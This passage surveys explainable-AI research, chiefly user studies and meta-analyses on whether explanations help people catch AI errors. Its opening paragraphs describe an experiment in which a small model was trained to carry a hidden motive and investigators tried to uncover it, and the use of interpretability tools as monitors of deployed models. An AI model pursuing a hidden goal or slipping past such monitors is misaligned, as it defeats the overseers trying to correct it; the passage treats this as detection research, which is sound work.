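In another experiment, Anthropic trained a small model to have a hidden motive and asked AI investigators to find it. Investigators who had the paragraphs, but not the data used to instil the motive, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is a large improvement for a team that can run many investigations, but a single investigation would probably still miss the motive.

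The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tool generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method impractical for analyzing every word of a long conversation or monitoring a model throughout its training.

By December, the company was relying more on such tools. In the update on his team's priorities, Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as a tractable approach and says these tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. He does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against dangerous behaviour. This limited role seems right, because a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, while text that wrongly makes a model look safe could lead to serious harm if nobody checked anything else.

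He also explains that his team shifted towards nearer-term safety work partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata's more hopeful view rests partly on an older image model. At first, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. Readable neurons would make the tracing in the addition example easier, because researchers could study the model itself instead of an imperfect copy.

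## Explanations that let a person check the answer

Even if a language model's written reasoning is not faithful, a reader can use it to check the answer, as with the population figures for Brazil. But the reasoning only helps if people check it, which depends largely on how much effort checking takes.

### Checking claims against documents

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system for checking factual claims. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. Participants could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. One of these traced the claim to a misleading quotation. The original author had written that a windmill on a good site could, within three years, generate as much energy as it took to build.

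A third of the participants also read an explanation that picked out the passages the verdict was based on. Another third read an explanation of the system's certainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone judged eight claims, four of which the system got wrong, and had up to five minutes for each. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research, then ticked the information they had based that decision on.

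| Information used | Everyone | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% | 45.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% | 31.0% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% | 15.8% | 19.6% | 25.5% |

The overall figure for explanations includes people who saw only the restated verdict. People who had a real explanation used it for about 60% of claims.

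Participants also opened the documents far more often than people usually follow links. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a language model's answers, people clicked a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Those sources were links to other websites, whereas Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict. The task in Warren and colleagues' study may also have seemed more serious.

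Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Reading the explanation is quicker, but the reader then has to trust the system's account of what the documents contain.

Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The explanations made no clear difference to either figure, so they did not increase overreliance in this experiment. The documents may be the reason, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group had them. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which made caution easier than it would be for a working fact-checker.

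### Who checks, and who trusts

After the task, participants rated how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more used its verdicts (a correlation of 0.425) and explanations (0.26) more often, but used the documents less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the differences in how often people used the verdicts, about 7% for the explanations and about 8% for the documents.

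Opening a document could also have lowered a participant's trust. Participants rated their trust at the end, so anyone who found that a document contradicted the verdict would have had good reason to give a low rating.

The overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the system also conflicts with the paper's correlations for the three groups, which are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar levels of trust and used the verdicts about equally often, so combining them could not produce a clearly positive correlation. The paper may have printed the wrong set of figures for the groups, since their average of −0.29 is the same as the correlation between trust and use of the documents. One would expect a positive link between trust and following advice, and participants' comments fit it, but its size is uncertain.

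### Explanations that are hard to check

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students puzzles with a picture missing from a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines of text from a language model. They could change their answer after each step.

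| | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but barely changed their confidence, while seeing the explanation made them more confident with little change in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students were right about a third of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so it did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

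These explanations were probably hard to check. To check a text that describes how the shapes change along each row, the student has to find the shapes and follow the changes, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle. A heat map does not show which rule connects the shapes.

Highlighted text can have the same weakness even when the task is easy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants could not do best by copying it. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation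 was usually a highlight on the words that most influenced the answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without highlights and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, though, explanations helped a little when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

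Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the opening, a hurried reader may stop there. The highlighted text does support the AI's answer, but to check that answer she would have to do the whole task herself by reading the rest of the review. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, highlighting both only when the AI was unsure, and having a person choose the highlights. None of these made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's confidence alone.

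### Explanations that point to the evidence

Cohen and colleagues also used LSAT questions and got a much better result. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, with an AI that answered six of them correctly.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Plus a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
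| Plus an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Plus a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. These students followed more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, and explanations rarely improve both. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

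An argument about an LSAT question uses the same words as the question, so a student can compare each step with the text. The expert's explanations were also in words but helped much less, perhaps because the language model set out more of the argument. Cohen and colleagues took the expert's explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences. The type of task may not fully explain why the results were better than for the visual puzzles, because each group had only 20 students and a newer model wrote the LSAT explanations.

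In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams for a quiz tournament and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the questions where they worked with the AIs, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

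When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one round, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence. The other disagreed with 80% confidence, but its explanation quoted the question. One player preferred the explanation with the quotation, and the team switched to the correct answer.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which were associated with correct answers and which with players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were signs of a correct answer, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording. Grounding in the evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both correct answers and players' choices.

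This result shows only an association, because the researchers did not vary the explanations. An AI may cite the right clue because it has the right answer. Teams also seldom changed an answer mainly because of an explanation. They relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of revisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on an explanation in 4.4%.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may accept wrong answers because checking them isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. A simple version of their account is that a person checks when:

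chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking leads to the right answer × value of being right > cost of checking

An explanation can change this decision by reducing the work of checking or by making an error easier to find. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation changes little. That could be why the highlighted reviews did not help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

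The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), and people chose the right exit more often. It did not clearly reduce overreliance in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. Searching a large maze takes much more effort than following the highlighted path, while solving a small one takes only a little more.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The description contained the same information as the highlight, but people had to trace the path through the maze themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong suggestion. This suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

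People also checked more when they had more to gain. Overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always leads to the right answer is worth, on average, 10 cents at the higher rate (0.2 × 50) and a fifth of a cent at the lower. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

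The maze is an unusually favourable case because a person can verify the answer by checking that the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. An argument about a legal puzzle can contain a flaw that highlighting doesn't show. Vasconcelos and colleagues also ensured that every explanation accurately described the path behind the suggestion, which real systems can't guarantee.

### Making people think first

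A designer can also change when people see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to stop people from quickly accepting the answer, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates. A user could have caught this by comparing the list with the photograph.

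In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also warned people when the AI was unsure. In three others, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the AI's suggestion. The results below are for the task of finding the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that make people think first |
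|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. By a rough calculation from these figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. The think-first designs would therefore suit work where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

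People rated these designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by asking users which they liked could therefore end up with one that leads them to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

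Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs helped participants find the right ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed such work. Only those who enjoyed it became clearly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Answering first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the visual-puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. In the quiz, teams usually adopted a correct answer when an AI offered one, but they failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. When a second opinion repeats a mistake, people can think the answer has already been checked.

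### Fraud analysts with real transactions

Professionals might get more from explanations than students and online workers do, because they know what to look for. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested this with analysts who review online purchases for card fraud. The shop's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. Purchases scoring below 500 go through automatically, those above 617 are generally refused, and analysts decide most of those in between. They can approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer.

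*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same shop, had reported that explanations made analysts more accurate. But half the purchases in its sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% of reviewed purchases in practice. An explanation that makes analysts more suspicious looks better in such a sample, because they have more fraud to catch and fewer honest customers to turn away.

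The earlier experiment also counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through analysts' mistakes:

share lost = [ α × *F* + (β + δ × λ) × *B* ] / [ (1 + λ) × *G* ]

*F* is the value of the fraudulent orders that analysts approved, *B* is the value of the good orders they blocked, and *G* is the value of all good orders. α is the cost to the shop of each dollar of approved fraud, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. β is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on the order. λ is the future business a good customer would bring, as a multiple of the order's value, and δ is the chance of losing that business.

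In an invented example, the good orders are worth $1,000, future business is ignored (λ = 0), α is 1.5 and β is 0.5. An analyst who approves a $200 fraud costs the shop $300, and one who blocks a good $100 order costs it $50, though a simple accuracy score would weight the two mistakes equally. Together they lose 35% of the possible revenue.

The three analysts from the earlier experiment reviewed 500 new purchases under each of seven conditions. They saw the purchase data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with one of five kinds of explanation. Three kinds came from the popular attribution methods SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. The other two were random or irrelevant, to test whether an explanation's content mattered. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the real methods improved decisions beyond what the score did. With so few analysts, the result may not hold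 beyond this team and shop, but the test was closer to real work than most.

The result makes sense if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check. The analysts could already see the addresses, the items and the card's history. An attribution showed which of these had raised the score, but not whether the cardholder had placed the order, which a phone call could settle. An explanation that helped the senior colleague ask the right question might be more useful than one that divided the score among these factors, though the experiment didn't test this.

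### When checking is impossible or costs too much

Some answers can't be checked when the decision has to be made. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income, but not whether she will repay the loan three years from now. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse can examine the patient, but the examination may be normal because the decline hasn't started. The loan officer and the nurse can check the facts that went into a prediction, but they need the model's past record to judge the prediction itself. Other questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no agreed answer.

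Sometimes the evidence exists, but the reader can't judge it. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, although unsourced statistics are no more reliable than other unsourced claims. A system could also quote only the passages that support its verdict. Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist, which a reader discovers only by trying to open them.

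Checking can also take so long that the AI saves no time. In an early trial of the fact-checking task, people had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. That was reasonable in an experiment about explanations, but a fact-checker who reads both documents in full may not need the AI's verdict. A search tool that found the documents might help more.

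People have less reason to check a more accurate model. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a perfect check is worth 10 cents on average when the AI is wrong one time in five, but only half a cent when it is wrong one time in 100. Most people would reasonably stop checking, and the few remaining errors would get through. Where one error could kill a patient, checking may still be worthwhile, but only if staff have the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

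## What the whole body of experiments shows

An experiment with three fraud analysts or 27 students can't show how much explanations help in general, so several researchers have pooled the results of many experiments. Their averages cover only the explanation methods that have been tested on people, and most methods never have been.

### How many methods researchers have tested on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. They read the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Of these, 128 reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works,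 that they had expected 30% or 40%.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts and required "human" or "user" just before one of a few words, such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It would have missed an abstract that described "a user study with 200 participants", because neither "study" nor "participants" was on the list. The total of 18,254 probably also includes many papers that only apply an existing method to new data, whose authors had less reason to run a user study.

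Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their 617 conference papers. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so that figure is approximate too. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included a test of the method with users. Suh and colleagues also note that if their own search had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. By any of these counts, researchers publish most explanation methods without testing them on users.

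Even papers that mention people often don't test anything on them. Of the 237 relevant papers in the group that Suh and colleagues read, 109 had no human evaluation. Some presented their method as explainable by design, and others assumed that an explanation would be clear if it was short or in ordinary language. Eleven papers in the group cited a 2017 article by Miller and colleagues that criticised the lack of testing, but five of those eleven included no test.

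### What the user studies leave out

Many of the studies that do involve people are too weak to show whether an explanation helps. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

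*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. Suh and colleagues found only about a fifth as many, which is another sign that their search missed a lot. Most of the papers did not give enough detail for others to repeat the study, and most did not discuss its limitations. The participants and tasks were usually very different from the people and decisions the explanation method was meant for.

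Most of the studies also lacked a baseline or placebo explanations. A baseline is a comparison condition, such as AI-only support. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the decision. It is a control, like a sugar pill in a drug trial, because people may slow down or feel reassured when they see any reasons on a screen.

In an invented example, people decide correctly 70% of the time alone, 76% with an AI's prediction, 78% with a placebo explanation added and 79% with a real one. A study that compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of nine points. Six of those points come from the prediction, two from the presence of an explanation and one from its content. Unlike most experiments, the fraud experiment could separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its presence, because it included random and irrelevant explanations.

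### How much explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between options, and their answers were clearly right or wrong. Haag left out 82 other articles because they had no comparison group. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as in the melanoma studies, because practice could account for part of their improvement.

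The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result to an effect size:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without them) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people get 70% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means the average rises to 75%.

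An effect size can also be expressed as the chance that a random person with explanations scores higher than a random person without them. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with the same spread, this chance is:

chance = Φ(effect size / √2)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula divides by √2 because the gap between two random people's scores varies more than one person's score does. If explanations made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

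| Explanations compared with | Effect size | Chance of a higher score with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 64.3% |
| AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| AI-only support, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| AI-only support, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 53.1% |
| AI-only support, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 57.8% |

People given an AI's prediction and an explanation did much better than people with no help, but nearly all of that gain came from the prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction had an effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would take people who typically get 70% right to 70.9%.

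Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the weakest studies reported the largest effects. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by asking, for example, whether it had assigned people to groups at random and whether it had dropped participants afterwards. In the low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance. In the high-risk studies it was 0.28, but that figure is uncertain because there were only four of them. Leaving those four out reduces the overall effect to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

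The ratings were also fairly generous. Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only problem was that the researchers had not published their plan in advance, since few in this field do. Without a published plan, some researchers could have chosen the analysis that made their explanations look best.

An effect this small helps explain why single experiments conflict. By the standard calculation, an experiment that gives explanations to one group and not to another needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, but only about 58 in each to detect an effect of 0.52. A typical experiment with a few hundred people can therefore show that AI helps, but whether it finds a benefit from explanations depends largely on chance.

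Haag concludes that how much explanations help depends heavily on the circumstances. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because five results account for most of the variation. Without them, the effect was 0.10 and the remaining results differed little more than they would by chance. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but the pattern fits a small benefit across most of these tasks at least as well as it fits large gains and losses that cancel out.

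A small benefit can still be worth having. If a company makes a million decisions a year, raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points means 9,000 more correct decisions. The company would have to weigh that against the time people spend reading explanations, which Haag's analysis doesn't cover.

### Whether the type of explanation matters

Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation. Compared with AI support without explanations, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, and these differences could be due to chance. The last two types had too few results to rule out a modest benefit or harm, so the analysis gives designers no good reason to choose one type over another.

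*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, similarly found that the way researchers made the maps had surprisingly little effect on how people performed, while the AI's accuracy mattered a great deal. Heat maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image.

This last finding matters because Haag left out experiments in which people predicted what a model would do. The effect of 0.09 therefore applies to people making decisions with a model's help. A developer who uses heat maps to look for faults in a model has a different task and may benefit more.

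Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. This would explain why, in the maze experiments, a highlighted path helped people catch mistakes but a description of the same path in words did not. Grouping explanations by type, such as "feature attributions" or "counterfactuals", mixes those that fit the task well with those that fit it badly, so their effects may average out. Haag's data can't confirm this because the analysis did not measure fit.

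### When people and AI work together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23).

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

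Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers put less effort into both and more into dividing the work between people and AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

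This result is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it comes largely from comparing different experiments. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, the difficulty of the task could hide a benefit from the explanations. The results also varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few experiments to test whether explanations help only in combination with something else.

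In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for such a combination in the same data. They noticed that participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and without ever learning whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better partner alone (effect size 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (−0.31). Both figures compare the pair with the better partner alone, so they don't mean that explanations without feedback made people less accurate than no explanations would have. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

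Explanations and feedback about errors could plausibly work together. If a system highlighted punctuation whenever its answer was wrong, users would learn to distrust those answers only if somebody told them which ones were wrong. Real explanations could contain similar clues, such as a heat map that tends to spread beyond the lungs when a diagnosis is mistaken.

The evidence for this is still thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the differences that Vaccaro's team had recorded, such as the type of task, and the pattern remained. They call their findings "by no means definitive".

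Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the settings where people most want explanations. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a loan officer waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### More trust than accuracy

Explanations seem to raise people's trust more than they improve their decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this relationship weak, and squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust.

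A correlation can be converted to an effect size by imagining two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without:

effect size = 2 × correlation / √(1 − correlation²)

A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.39, more than four times the 0.09 that Haag found for decisions. The comparison is rough, because the two analyses cover different studies and some of the trust studies may not have compared two such groups. But it is consistent with the melanoma experiment, in which explanations raised dermatologists' trust without clearly raising their accuracy.

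The correlation doesn't prove that explanations cause trust, because people who already trust a system may also be more inclined to call it understandable in a survey. Atf and Lewis also describe their selection of studies inconsistently. They report excluding purely qualitative studies, but then count 30 of the 90 as using interviews, observation and similar methods. The other 60 measured trust with questionnaires.

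People who trust an AI more may not make better decisions, because they may also follow more of its wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. Confidence can mislead people in the same way, as it did the students in Cohen and colleagues' study.

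A good explanation should sometimes lower trust. If it shows a doctor that a model diagnoses pneumonia from collarbones, she ought to trust the model less. A researcher who measured success by the average rise in trust would count that explanation as a failure. Atf and Lewis distinguish between giving people selected information to make them trust a system and giving them what they need to judge it for themselves, but their average includes both.

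Trust can also depend little on explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a digital tool to calculate their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated a detailed account of the calculation, but it did not noticeably change whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had built it.

### The case for firmer foundations

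Researchers who accept these results still disagree about what to do next. In a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have agreed on what an explanation should achieve, and how to tell whether it had succeeded, before producing methods. Only 11% of the papers they analysed formally defined a goal for their explanations.

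In one survey of practitioners, about 53% said they chose an explanation method because it was easy to use or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either never checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or assumed that they were. About three-quarters still found explanations at least moderately helpful, though people who like a method may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

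Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state a precise goal in each paper, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether explanations are faithful to the model, name a real use for their method and try it in that setting. They also want researchers to check automatic scores against human performance. For example, researchers often score an explanation by how little it changes when the input changes slightly. Under this proposal, they would first have to show that loan officers make better decisions with explanations that score well.

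One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, and the theory came later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy kept rising on shared tests. Nobody has a comparable measure for explanations. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, Srinivas (2026) is unsure whether the field has made meaningful progress. Srinivas hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition test that computer vision researchers used for years.

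A single challenge may not suit explanations, though, since an applicant and a developer need different things from them. The position paper itself advises against one universal benchmark. Hullman complains more broadly that dozens of position papers have tried to say what the field is missing, often too vaguely for researchers to know when they have fixed it. The checklist is more concrete, but researchers could satisfy much of it with a careful definition and still produce an explanation that doesn't help anyone.

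### The case for better user studies

Pičulin and colleagues give priority to studying people, because explainable AI is supposed to meet society's needs and an automatic score can't show that it does. They want higher standards for user studies, more recognition for researchers who run them, and less reliance on automatic tests. Their position is largely compatible with the checklist, which also includes testing with users. The two position papers differ mainly in emphasis, because a user study can show that an explanation fails even without an agreed definition of an explanation.

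Haag's results support this view because the size of the reported benefit depended on the quality of the study. Berger and colleagues' results also support it, because if explanations help only people who have had a chance to learn from them, most existing experiments could not have found the benefit.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, and few laboratories could recruit the 3,800 people needed to detect an effect of 0.09. A laboratory with less money could study tasks where it has reason to expect a large effect, such as those where an explanation makes an answer much quicker to check. If a study needs thousands of participants to detect an explanation's benefit, that benefit may be too small to justify adding the explanation to a loan officer's screen.

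### The case for moving away from current methods

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think it would not be enough to reform the explanations that software adds to an opaque model to win users' trust. They do not object to readable models, or to developers using the same tools to find faults.

The central argument is that any explanation simple enough for a user to follow leaves out or misstates what a large model did, while an accurate one is too complicated to follow. If people could understand an explanation that matched the model completely, the model would not be opaque.

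They would rather have qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify it if it performs well. Users would then rely on the certificate, as patients rely on paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Researchers would keep studying the insides of models as a technical subject, without promising that the public will understand the results.

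The pooled experiments give some support to Afroogh and colleagues' proposal for certificates, because most of the improvement in people's decisions came from the AI's predictions. A certificate would show users how good those predictions are, which explanations have not reliably done. The Swedish screening trial is close to what Afroogh and colleagues propose.

Some of the evidence cited to show that explanations can do harm is weaker than suggested. In one experiment, clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions with heat maps meant to explain them. But accuracy fell at least as much when they saw the predictions without the maps, so the drop was caused by the model's bias.

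The dilemma also applies only to explanations that try to describe a whole model. A statement about one decision can be both simple and true. In the invented bank example, "you would have got the loan if your debt had been low" is exactly right, and the applicant can use it without understanding the rest of the model. It leaves a lot out, but it is misleading only if the bank presents it as the full reason.

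People like CK, the woman refused a phone contract, would still need explanations if AI systems were certified. She might learn from a certificate that a credit model is right about 95% of customers, but not whether she was among the other 5% or which entry in her file to dispute. European law entitles her to an explanation of her own result.

The averages justify warning people not to assume that an explanation will improve decisions. But they are a poor reason to give up on explanations altogether, because they mostly come from short experiments in which people chose between a few answers and never learned whether they were right. Those experiments can't show whether an explanation helps someone who was refused a loan to correct their file, or helps a developer to find a fault before a hospital buys the model. Studying those uses would do more to settle the dispute than averaging more of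 the existing experiments.
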